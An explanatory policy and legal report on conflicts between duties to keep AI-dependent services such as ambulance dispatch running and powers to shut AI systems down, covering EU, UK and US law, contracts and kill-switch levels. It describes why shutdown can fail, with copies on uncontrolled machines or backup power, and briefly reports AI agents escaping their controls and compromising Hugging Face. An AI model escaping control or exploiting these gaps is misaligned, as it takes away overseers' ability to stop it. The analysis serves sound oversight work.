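# Duties to keep AI services running and the power to shut them down

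## What do a duty to keep running and a power to shut down mean, and when do they conflict?

Hospitals, power grids, banks and public authorities increasingly rely on AI for services that must always be available. Whoever runs such a service often has a continuity duty, a legal or contractual obligation to keep the service available or restore it within a set time. Some governments and companies hold a shutdown power, the legal authority to stop or restrict an AI system or to order someone else to do so. This power is of little use without a shutdown capability, the technical means to stop the system, and different parties often hold the two. The duty and the power can conflict when an AI system that someone needs to stop also supports a service that someone must keep running.

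Suppose an ambulance dispatch centre, which must answer emergency calls at every hour, uses an AI that listens to each call, ranks it by urgency and proposes which crew to send. One night, after an update, the AI starts to rank chest pain as non-urgent when the caller has a strong accent. The supervisor on shift wants to switch it off at once. But calls keep coming, and if nothing takes over the ranking, switching the AI off may leave more people waiting than its errors would.

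The case is invented, but it is close to real ones. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, a figure that includes both centres with AI on live calls and centres that are only considering it. Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023. According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), the department adopted the tool without acting on a 2019 memo, which warned that such a tool might treat callers differently by race, accent or disability. Experts now want the department to suspend the tool until a public evaluation is complete.

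### What a duty or an order attaches to

Whether the supervisor may switch the AI off depends on what the centre has promised to keep running. The example involves four things that are easy to confuse.

The essential service is answering calls and sending ambulances. A service is essential, as the term is used here, if its interruption threatens life, safety or the basic working of the economy or the state. The operator is the organisation that uses AI to deliver the service, in this case the dispatch centre. Its system includes the call software, maps, screens and connection to a model that it has installed. The model is the trained network that turns the words of a call into a ranking, and the same model may also be answering tax questions and writing code for thousands of other customers. The provider is the company that develops the model or supplies access to it.

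The EU AI Act already draws some of these distinctions. Under its *Recital 97*, a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. The Act's definition of "provider" is broader than the one used here, since it also covers a firm that sells a finished AI system under its own name. The distinctions are not always clear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to vocabulary that was developed for older kinds of software and does not fit large language models well. Still, the parties are usually distinct in practice. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the developer who trains a model is not in general the party that serves it, and that neither of them is the user.

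Now suppose the centre's continuity duty attaches to the service. If the call-takers can rank calls by hand from printed question cards, the supervisor can switch the AI off without breaching the duty. The next caller waits a little longer, but an ambulance still comes. If the centre cut its staff after buying the AI, and nobody on shift has ranked a call by hand in two years, switching it off stops the service and breaches the duty. The model, the fault and the decision to stop are the same in both cases, but the fallback is different. A fallback is the manual process, earlier model, other supplier or reduced service that takes over when an AI stops. Stopping a model therefore breaches a duty to keep a service running only if the service stops too.

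"Stops" has to include falling below the required standard, because a slow fallback can breach a duty that sets a number, such as a maximum response time, without any outage. A duty may also apply to something other than the service. If a contract promises that a named model will be available 99.9% of the time, shutting that model down for long enough breaches the contract even if the ambulances keep running well.

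Shutdown orders vary in the same way. An order against the operator's system affects one dispatch centre. An order against the model affects every service built on it, including centres where it has ranked every call correctly. The reason for that order may be unrelated to ambulances. An order that closes the provider takes away all of its models.

How much disruption a stop causes also depends on what the AI does in the service. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatch as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* examples include an AI that ranks calls to 112, the European emergency number, in that category but exclude one that only transcribes them. The category concerns risk to callers, but it also matches the disruption from a stop fairly well, because a centre can take notes if it loses transcription but has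 to find another way to rank calls if it loses ranking. The requirements for these systems do not apply yet. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a law firm's guide, gives a start date of 2 December 2027, and 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

### From slowing a system to cutting the power

"Shutting down" can mean many different acts. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a guide for policymakers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sorts them by intervention level, from hardware and buildings up to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with the technical control to carry out a stop, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Each level also allows both surgical and blunt actions. For example,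 someone who controls a network can block one address or cut the links between many, and someone who controls a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

The level at which a shutdown acts therefore doesn't determine how many people it affects. Disconnecting one chip disrupts fewer people than withdrawing a popular model, even though the chip is at a deeper level. Any single ranking from mild to blunt is a simplification, including the rough one that follows.

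| Intervention | Who can carry it out | What else it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the system | The provider, through limits on requests; the operator, for its own traffic | Other work that shares the same limit |
| Disable a capability | The provider, or the operator through its own permissions | Tasks that need the capability, such as sending crews automatically |
| Suspend users | The provider, for customer accounts; the operator, for its staff | Everything a suspended customer runs on that account |
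| Return to an earlier version | The provider, if it still serves one; the operator, if it can choose versions | Functions that only the newer version has |
| Stop the model | The provider, on servers it controls | Every operator that depends on the model |
| Close the facility | The data centre's operator | Other models and other tenants in the building |
| Cut the power | The utility, the grid operator or the government | The whole facility, and possibly others on the same supply |

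Much of the upper half already exists, for commercial reasons. Ansari found published request limits for services from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's ranged from 50 requests a minute in the lowest tier to 4,000 in a higher one. Companies use these limits for billing, preventing abuse and sharing out capacity, and a regulator could use them too. All four companies also had at least partial procedures for suspending customers or retiring a model version. Ansari judges these tools ready for use, but that judgement assumes that the company running the model cooperates. A skilled person who retrains the model can defeat the controls built into it, though controls on the provider's own servers may be harder to defeat.

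The operator has less power to shut down the model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes controls that halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The dispatch supervisor could use those controls, but she could not withdraw the model from anyone else.

This report calls steps short of full shutdown "graduated measures". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring companies to be able to throttle a system, disable a capability, suspend the system or shut it down. The Secretary would also consider requiring them to be able to move operations that rely on the AI to a backup or an earlier version. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reported that the bill was still in committee in mid-September.

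Further down the scale, methods of stopping a model become less precise but no more certain to work. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out six steps, from monitoring to cutting off grid electricity, and explains why each may fail. A developer's stop fails if copies of the model are running on machines the developer does not control. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, retrains it and runs it on rented capacity. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to switch the model off. Cutting the power comes last because it is the most costly and least precise step, and it may not work. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and carried on with on-site backup power.

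How hard it is to shut down an AI system depends more on where it has to be stopped than on how much force is used. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." He called stopping a system everywhere in the world almost impossible. The dispatch centre only needs a local cutoff, so almost all of the difficulty is in what happens to callers afterwards.

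Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. For a service that people depend on, a measure that sounds mild can be more disruptive than a full stop. If the provider slows the ranking AI to a tenth of its speed, callers queue behind it, whereas if the provider stops it outright, the calls may pass straight to people. An order aimed at some users can also end up affecting all of them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at scale, so the order led to what Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) called "a de facto global shutdown" of the models.

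### Designs that stop and designs that carry on

Engineers had to choose between stopping and continuing long before AI, and they have names for the two answers.

A fail-safe design responds to a fault by going to a safe condition, which often means stopping. Under the standard ISO 25010:2023, as reproduced in arc42's *fail safe*, a product has this quality if, after a failure, it switches to a safe mode or returns to a safe state on its own. In a refinery, for example, a separate safety system halts the process when instruments detect hazardous conditions. The owner loses production, but the shutdown reduces the risk of a fire.

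A fail-operational design has to keep working through a fault because stopping is dangerous. A car driving itself at motorway speed, for example, cannot safely switch off its electronics. NXP, a chip maker, describes highly automated cars as having enough redundancy and diversity to continue full operation after detecting a fault. Texas Instruments (2020) gives a smaller example, a motor with two separately driven windings around a single rotor. If one winding fails, the other keeps the rotor turning with reduced function.

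The motor's failing winding is itself fail-safe. It stops without dragging on the healthy winding, so the motor keeps running. A dispatch centre needs the same arrangement, in which its AI can stop at any moment without interrupting the service.

The comparison is limited because a broken winding is fairly easy to notice, whereas an AI that misjudges accents still answers on time and in the right format. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* describes partitions that let a system reach a safe state when one part has begun producing incorrect outputs, but somebody must still recognise that the outputs are incorrect. The standby must also be different enough not to share the fault, because a second copy of the same model would rank the same callers wrongly.

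### Three kinds of conflict

Separating the objects and the interventions shows that "the duty to keep running conflicts with the power to shut down" describes three situations, which need different fixes.

Sometimes the law forbids a shutdown. A health ministry might require the provider to keep the ranking model available to every dispatch centre while a safety regulator orders the provider to withdraw it, and the provider cannot obey both. The conflict is most direct when the continuity duty applies to the model or system itself. It can also arise when the duty applies only to the service but the service has no fallback, because nobody can then stop the model or system without stopping the service. Only a rule about which command prevails, or a fallback that lets the provider obey both, can resolve the conflict.

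In other cases the law permits a shutdown but also penalises it. The supervisor may switch the AI off, but the centre then misses its response times and faces a fine, a damages claim or the loss of its contract. The provider is often better protected. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's article from July 2026, found that most AI contracts do not promise full uptime and let the provider suspend the service without liability. The operator therefore tends to bear the cost, and is also likely to be the first to notice a problem. Providers also have reasons to hesitate. Colgan and colleagues list a developer's commercial or legal concerns among the reasons the gentler steps might fail, and Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial. A safe harbour, which frees a party from liability if it acted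 under stated conditions, addresses this problem but does not help a provider under two contradictory orders.

The remaining conflict is technical. No statute forbids the stop and nobody would be fined for it, but engineers have made the system hard to stop, usually for good reasons and often to satisfy a continuity duty. The backup generators that keep a data centre running through a blackout also keep it running when the authorities cut the power. Spare copies of a model that take over when a server fails may also take over when someone shuts that server down on purpose. The supervisor may have a legal right to press stop and a safe harbour for doing so, but a standby copy can still pick up the next call a second later and make the same mistake about the caller's accent.

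## Which duties to keep running already apply to AI services?

Hardly any law now in force requires a company to keep an AI model running. Most existing duties apply to the hospitals, grid companies, banks and data centres that use or support the model, and most of these duties require them to prepare for interruptions. An operator that stops its AI for a good reason therefore seldom breaks the law by doing so, and is more likely to miss a time limit or breach a contract.

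How a duty is drafted affects what counts as a breach. A duty to manage risk requires reasonable precautions, such as backups, trained staff and a tested plan. The dispatch centre in the earlier example meets this duty if its call-takers have question cards and have practised using them, even on a night when the cards slow everyone down. A duty to deliver a result requires an outcome, such as restoring a system within two hours. Anyone who takes longer is in breach, whatever the reason, unless the rule has an exception.

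A justified stop can satisfy a duty to manage risk, because stopping a faulty system is a precaution. If the centre has no cards and nobody who can use them, it was already in breach before the supervisor stopped the system, and the stop only reveals the breach.

### EU rules on cybersecurity and critical entities

The EU's general cybersecurity law is *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), commonly called NIS2. It binds medium-sized and larger organisations in listed sectors, including energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure. It also binds some smaller ones, for example where a disruption could significantly affect public safety or health. Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to networks and information systems. The listed measures include business continuity, backup management, disaster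 recovery and crisis management, but the list does not set a required level of availability.

The directive binds cloud and data centre companies, among others, and may also bind AI providers. It defines cloud computing as on-demand remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, and its recitals include software sold as a service. A company that sells access to a model over the internet plausibly fits this definition, but one that only publishes a model for others to run probably does not. Either way, a hospital that buys from an AI provider must account for that supplier's weaknesses in its own security measures.

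The directive divides the organisations it covers into "essential" and "important" entities. Member states must set the maximum fine for essential entities at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. The fines are for failing to take the required measures or to report an incident, not for an outage in itself.

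Under this scheme, a safety stop may be both a response to an incident and an incident itself. An "incident" is any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. If an AI corrupts the ranking of emergency calls, that could be an incident. Article 21 requires organisations to handle incidents, which includes containing them, so switching the AI off may be part of compliance. But the stop also makes the service unavailable, so it may count as an incident too. If the stop's effects are serious enough, the operator owes the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. Under Article 23, notifying the authorities does not itself increase the operator's liability.

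*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (European Commission, 2024) sets out when cloud and data centre companies must report service disruptions. A cloud company must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report if availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users, or over a million of them, whichever is fewer. A data centre company must report any complete outage, however short.

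"Limited availability" includes a service that is considerably slower than usual or lacks some functions, so measures short of a shutdown can also trigger a report. For example, a cloud provider that drastically slows a dangerous model for two hours may have to report the slowdown even though the model stayed online. Scheduled interruptions are exempt, but an emergency stop is almost always unscheduled. One recital extends the exemption to interruptions under a "pre-determined contractual agreement", and a provider might argue that this covers a suspension clause. That argument is doubtful because the recital gives such agreements as an example of scheduled interruptions. Even if the exemption does not apply, the provider only has to report the stop, which remains lawful.

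The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a companion law usually called the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, covers hazards of every kind, including floods and sabotage. It binds only organisations that a member state has individually identified as critical, and the states had until 17 July 2026 to identify them. SpringLex's *Article 13 Resilience measures of critical entities* (2022) sets out the main duty, which is again to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures. These include measures to recover from incidents and resume the essential service, taking alternative supply chains into account. The maximum fine varies by country because Article 22 leaves penalties to the member states (SpringLex, *Article 22 Penalties*, 2022).

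Banks and digital infrastructure companies are exempt from these resilience measures because other EU laws cover them. The directive therefore applies to a hospital or grid company that uses AI, but not to the data centre where the model runs. In a July 2026 communication, the European Union (2026) encouraged critical entities to shift from protecting infrastructure to keeping the essential service running, and to look beyond their direct dependencies. For a hospital, that could mean finding out which model its triage software relies on. The advice isn't binding, but it favours an operator that wants to stop an AI, because the aim is to keep care going rather than any particular system.

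### Stricter continuity duties in finance

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies. A bank must have a continuity policy for keeping its critical or important functions running, as well as backups, spare computing capacity and a target recovery time for each function. It must test its plans at least once a year. All but the smallest firms must include cyberattacks and a switch to backup systems in those tests.

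A bank remains fully responsible for work done by a supplier. For any technology service that supports a critical or important function, the bank needs a documented and tested plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business. A bank that relies on an AI provider to detect fraud therefore has something close to a legal duty to have a fallback, because it has to identify an alternative and plan the move in advance.

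DORA also requires firms to have some ability to stop a service. Under Article 9, they must design their network connections so that they can be "instantaneously severed or segmented" to prevent contagion. Article 11 requires plans that activate containment measures without delay. A bank can therefore cut off a misbehaving AI with tools that DORA, a continuity law, requires it to build. Financial supervisors can also require a bank to suspend a supplier.

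In places, DORA comes close to requiring a result. Financial firms must set recovery times that ensure they meet agreed service levels even in extreme scenarios. The Commission's detailed rules require central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller and guarantee their trades, to plan for a maximum recovery time of two hours for critical functions. If a central counterparty stopped an AI that clearing depended on and had no replacement, it would struggle to defend an outage longer than two hours, however good its reason for stopping the AI. DORA leaves fines for financial firms to national law.

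### Resilience requirements for the AI system itself

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, unlike these laws, applies to the AI system itself. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, concludes that robustness and cybersecurity under the Act both require resilience against performance disruptions.

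Recital 75, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX (2024), suggests that this requirement is not a duty to keep the system on, though it could sound like one when read alone. The recital describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when it detects certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries. Recitals guide how a law is read and don't create duties of their own, but this one makes it hard to argue that a well-designed stop violates Article 15. It would be easier to argue that a system violates the article if it crashes whenever it receives an unusual input.

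The duty falls on the provider, as the Act broadly defines the term. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set the start date at December 2027 for emergency dispatch and the other uses in Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before their start date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2030.

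Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity, but it contains no uptime requirement.

### The UK regime and its extension to data centres

The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 come from an earlier EU directive and bind operators of essential services above certain sizes. In electricity supply, the threshold is 250,000 customers or two gigawatts of generation. *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a spring 2026 analysis by the law firm CMS, explains the present duty and how the Bill would change it. Operators must take measures to prevent incidents and limit their impact, with the aim of keeping the essential service running. The maximum fine is £17 million.

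The Bill was at report stage in the House of Commons when CMS wrote. Even after it becomes law, most of its duties will need further regulations before they apply. It would cover data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the centre only for its own use. Large AI data centres exceed both thresholds many times over.

The Bill could also apply directly to AI providers. A regulator could designate a company as a "critical supplier" if an incident on the company's networks could disrupt an essential service, with a significant effect on the economy or daily life. A company whose model many hospitals or grid operators rely on might well qualify. The Bill leaves the duties of critical suppliers to later regulations.

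A small change to the duty to prevent and limit incidents would be the most useful one for an operator that wants to stop an AI. The duty now focuses solely on continuity of service, but it would also cover a compromised system that is still delivering the service. An operator that disconnects a compromised AI could cite the new wording. CMS advises electricity companies to give containment and recovery as much weight as continuity. The operator would still have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and give full details within 72. Serious breaches would carry fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A proposed amendment would add provisions on AI shutdown to the same Bill.

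### US sector rules and the duty to serve

The United States has no general law like NIS2, so continuity duties come from each sector's own rules.

The electricity industry has some of the strictest duties to keep services running. Companies that own or run the high-voltage grid must follow mandatory reliability standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes and federal regulators approve. One standard requires companies to manage risk by having recovery plans for critical computer systems. Another requires a specific result, which is that grid operators restore the balance of supply and demand within 15 minutes of suddenly losing a large generator. A grid operator that switches off a forecasting AI while the grid is stable violates neither standard. If it switches the AI off during an emergency and then misses the 15-minute deadline, it may violate the second.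 The Federal Power Act set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, and regulators have since raised it for inflation.

Health rules are looser. The security rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals to have backups, a disaster recovery plan and a plan for working in emergency mode. The rule protects electronic patient data and does not set how quickly patients must receive care. A hospital can therefore turn off a diagnostic AI and still comply if it keeps its records safe and accessible. Violations carry civil fines that rise with the degree of fault.

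Telephone companies that deliver 911 calls must take reasonable measures to keep the service reliable, such as backup power and separate circuits, and certify those measures every year. The rules cover the route the call takes but not the software that ranks it on arrival, so the dispatch supervisor could switch off her AI without affecting the phone company's compliance.

Section 214 of the Communications Act prohibits a telecommunications carrier from discontinuing, reducing or impairing service to a community without the regulator's approval, although the regulator can authorise a temporary or emergency interruption. This rule could apply if a carrier ran its network through an AI and stopping the AI degraded service to a whole town. The carrier's quickest defence would be a fallback that kept anyone's service from getting worse.

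The broadest and oldest US duty to keep services running is the duty to serve. English and American courts long held that certain businesses, such as innkeepers, ferries and carriers, had to serve on reasonable terms anyone who asked. Regulators and legislatures extended this duty to gas, water, electricity and telephone companies, usually in exchange for a protected territory. A utility must connect customers in its area, provide adequate service without unfair discrimination, and get permission before abandoning the service. Section 451 of California's Public Utilities Code, for instance, requires every utility to maintain "adequate, efficient, just, and reasonable service".

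Service can be "adequate" without being uninterrupted, and state commissions judge it in context when they decide whether to order improvements or impose fines. Courts in many states also limit what customers can recover for an outage unless the utility was grossly negligent. A utility that stops a faulty AI but keeps supplying power has not failed to serve. If the power goes out, a commission would probably ask whether the danger justified stopping the AI and why the utility had no substitute.

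AI providers do not currently have a utility's duty to keep serving customers. They have no protected territory, and no general rule requires them to accept every customer or get permission before retiring a model. If a legislature treated them as utilities, the ban on abandoning service without permission would deserve the most attention, because it would restrict a provider's decision to stop, which a duty to make plans does not.

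### What a critical infrastructure designation would change

A critical infrastructure designation is an official decision that a sector, company or asset is vital. Its legal effect varies by country. In the EU, a company that a member state identifies as a critical entity must meet the resilience duties described above. In the UK, the government named data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which brought them government support, but binding duties for them depend on the Bill.

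The United States currently designates 16 sectors as critical infrastructure. Designation mostly brings help, and doesn't by itself oblige anyone to stay open. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, from August 2026, lists benefits including incident response and continuity services, cybersecurity software and tailored threat intelligence, often free. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, from early 2024, attributes this focus on help to the system's history. Officials built it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to share information about threats, so they had little reason to keep it narrow, and it now includes casinos and office buildings. Congress added a regulatory duty in 2022, when it passed a law on reporting cyber incidents.

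In 2026, several groups called for AI to be designated a critical infrastructure sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, led the campaign with its August report, *The Invisible Backbone*. The report defines the AI sector as the organisations and facilities whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI. This includes model developers, data centres, chip makers and the platforms that deliver models to users. The report then applies a four-part test from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The assets must form a coherent sector, their disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must leave a gap, and the sector must benefit from coordination.

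The central argument is that a few companies build the models that many other sectors use, so a flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it. The report recommends that the President designate the sector in a national security memorandum and assign it a lead agency. CyberScoop reports that the group wants CISA in that role. The sector would come under the incident reporting law, and the government would identify its most important companies and write security and resilience standards with them. The report also recommends that Congress direct CISA to audit data centres and develop enforceable security standards, and fund research on securing AI infrastructure.

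None of these recommendations sets an uptime figure or provides for a deliberate shutdown. The threats in the report are attackers who take an AI offline or corrupt it while it appears to work normally. Whether designation would make AI harder to stop therefore depends on the standards that followed. A standard on staying available might make a shutdown much harder, while one on guarding model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, would have little effect.

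*Securing the Stack* (June 2026), from the Washington think tank American Security Project, is closer to the second kind. It calls for AI data centres to become the 17th sector and for "continuity of compute", meaning keeping those centres running through both intentional threats and unintentional failures, to be a national security priority. This definition makes no allowance for intentional but legitimate interruptions, such as a shutdown ordered by a regulator. If a binding standard copied it without adding an exception, operators would have to keep the computers themselves running, and even an excellent manual fallback would not help them meet the duty.

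Designation also faces practical objections. The Mercatus Center argues that the existing sectors are far too broad to serve as a basis for regulation, since official figures attribute more than half of the US economy to just three of them. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop to expect agencies to fight over which would lead, and recalled that the space industry had sought its own designation without success. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space already had regulators, while no comparable authority oversees AI's risks. This supports giving AI a sector more than it shows that the sector would work. Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's risk management centre, observed that the 16 existing sectors already function very differently.

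No government appears to have designated a company as critical infrastructure because it develops AI models. Kolasky expects OpenAI and Anthropic to receive a US designation eventually, which implies that they don't have one yet. Designating them might not require a new critical infrastructure sector. Hayden said that ANCHOR-CI, a programme the Department of Homeland Security launched in July 2026, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

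The nearest European case is in finance, where EU supervisors published their first list of critical technology suppliers under DORA in November 2025. The 19 companies on it included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three sell access to AI models, but they were listed because financial firms depend on their technology services in general. China is harder to assess because it does not publish a full list of its critical infrastructure operators.

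### Uptime promises in contracts

An AI provider's most direct duty to keep running usually comes from terms it wrote into its own contracts. Many customers get no uptime promise, and those who do generally pay for it. In 2025 OpenAI promised 99.9% uptime to customers who bought capacity in advance. Anthropic's comparable tier had a target of 99.5%, and a target is weaker than a promise. In its agreement for Bedrock, a service for using models from several companies, Amazon committed to 99.9% uptime each month.

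In a 30-day month, which has 43,200 minutes, a promise of 99.9% uptime allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. A promise of 99.5% allows 216 minutes, or 3.6 hours.

| Promised availability | Downtime allowed in 30 days | After a two-hour stop | After a one-day stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | Missed | Missed |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | Missed | Missed |
| 99.5% | 3.6 hours | Met | Missed |
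| 99% | 7.2 hours | Met | Missed |

A two-hour stop reduces monthly uptime to 99.72%, and a one-day stop reduces it to 96.67%, assuming nothing else goes wrong. An investigation into why a model has become dangerous could easily take longer than a day, so a serious safety stop would break all of these uptime promises unless the contract made an exception.

The usual remedy is a service credit, a discount on the bill. Under Amazon's 2025 schedule, the credit was 10% if monthly uptime fell below 99.9%, 25% below 99% and 100% below 95%. On a monthly bill of $10,000, Amazon would owe $1,000 for a stop of between 44 minutes and seven hours, $2,500 after 7.2 hours and the full $10,000 after 36 hours. The credit for one customer is modest, but a provider that withdraws a popular model may owe credits to all the model's customers at once. The steps also give a provider a reason to restart a model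 within 43 minutes, but much less reason to hurry after that until the seventh hour.

Exceptions can remove even that cost. Amazon's agreement excluded downtime that resulted from a suspension under the contract. The NEPIC article found that most AI contracts let the provider suspend service without liability. Whether a provider is protected depends on the grounds the contract allows, which commonly include misuse by the customer, a security threat to the service and a legal requirement. A clause limited to the customer's misuse would not protect a provider that withdraws a model because the model itself has become dangerous.

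A force majeure clause excuses a party that cannot perform because of events beyond its control. Many mention acts of government, so a compulsory shutdown order would often qualify, though perhaps not if the provider's own violation led to the order. A voluntary shutdown would normally not qualify, since the provider chose it. The clause therefore protects a provider that waits for an order better than one that shuts down before an order is issued.

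The operator is in a weaker position because a service credit is often its only remedy for missed uptime, and the amount is unrelated to what the interruption costs. A dispatch centre that pays $10,000 a month for its AI might receive $1,000 after a two-hour stop, while it faces claims from callers who waited too long. Uptime is also the wrong measure for safety, since it generally counts whether the model responds. A model that ranks every chest pain as non-urgent can still score 100%.

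## Who can already order or carry out the shutdown of an AI system?

The companies that provide or operate an AI system can shut it down fastest, usually within minutes. European regulators can order a shutdown, but normally only after weeks or months of procedure. US authorities have no general power to order one and must rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Very few of these powers require whoever uses them to consider the hospitals or grid companies that depend on the AI.

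### Providers and operators

A provider's contracts commonly allow it to suspend a customer in an emergency, and it rarely has to check first what the customer uses the model for.

Some providers also want to be able to shut systems down without a human decision. According to Axios, OpenAI overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic shutdown could be very fast, but the company would have to determine in advance which services rely on the system, because nobody would check at the time.

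An operator hardly needs a legal power to stop using an AI, because normally no law or contract obliges it to continue. The EU AI Act will make stopping a duty in some cases. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, lists the Act as in force, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the articles that bind providers and operators of high-risk systems. Those articles would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026.

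| Article | Who acts | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider builds the control, the operator's staff use it | A stop button or similar procedure | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 20 | The provider | Immediate correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall of a system that breaches the Act | Same dates |
| 26 | The operator | Suspension of a system that may present a risk | Same dates |
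| 79 | National authorities | Orders to correct, withdraw or recall a system | 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | The European Commission | Requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |

Under Article 14, the stop must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", so the designer has to consider what happens after the halt. An AI that ranks calls would meet this requirement if it handed each call to a person when it halted, but probably not if it froze the queue. The article covers only the system, so it doesn't require the dispatch centre to have enough people to take the calls.

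Article 20 lets the provider choose among remedies, including a correction that keeps the service running. The choice matters to operators because, under the Act, a withdrawal ends further supply, while a recall takes systems already in use out of service. A hospital that runs the software on its own machines might keep it after a withdrawal, but a hospital that uses it over the internet would probably lose access in either case.

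Article 26 requires an operator to suspend an AI system if the operator has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It has no exception for services without a fallback. The definition of risk, which comes from EU product law, leaves room for some weighing because it covers only harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A dispatch centre could argue that a few misranked calls fall within that limit, but it would struggle to defend an AI that routinely gives chest pain a lower priority when callers have strong accents. Once the duty to suspend applies, a centre with nobody trained to rank calls by hand would have to breach either Article 26 or its duty to keep answering emergencies.

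### European regulators

Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that polices product safety, first evaluates the system. If it finds a breach of the Act, it orders the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. The company normally gets at least ten working days to comment before the order, so the deadline falls about five weeks after the evaluation. The authority can skip this step if the matter is urgent for health or safety reasons. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban or restrict the system on its national market.

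Authorities cannot yet enforce much with this power, because they need a breach and the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. To stop a dangerous triage AI today, an authority would need a different violation, such as a breach of one of the Act's prohibitions, or a different law.

A regulator has already used data protection law to take an AI service offline quickly. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day and restored it four weeks later. The authority acted on privacy grounds, so it may have no power over a model that endangers people without mishandling their data.

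EU product law requires market surveillance authorities to act in proportion to the actual or potential harm from a breach, but it does not mention harm from removing the product. A company could still challenge an order as disproportionate under general EU law, and a court would probably then consider the patients or callers affected, but the system might have been off for weeks by then.

The July 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act, exclusive powers over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities keep authority over the exceptions, which include safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, and regulated products, such as medical devices. They also keep authority over a dispatch tool that a software firm has built on another company's model. Where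 the AI Office has authority, it can order a company to recall a system or make it inoperable.

Several steps slow the Office down. It must send the company its preliminary findings before it formally finds a breach, and it must notify the national authority concerned before it restricts or withdraws a system. If a national authority asks it to act, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. A company that ignores a corrective order may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The new articles do not require the Office to assess which services rely on the system, though the national authority has a chance to raise the matter when it is notified.

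The Commission holds the power over the models themselves. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments from it. The article sets no deadline. A measure has to be "necessary and appropriate", which lets the Commission consider services that depend on the model, but the Commission has no specific duty to consult the regulators of hospitals, banks or power grids before it takes a model off the market.

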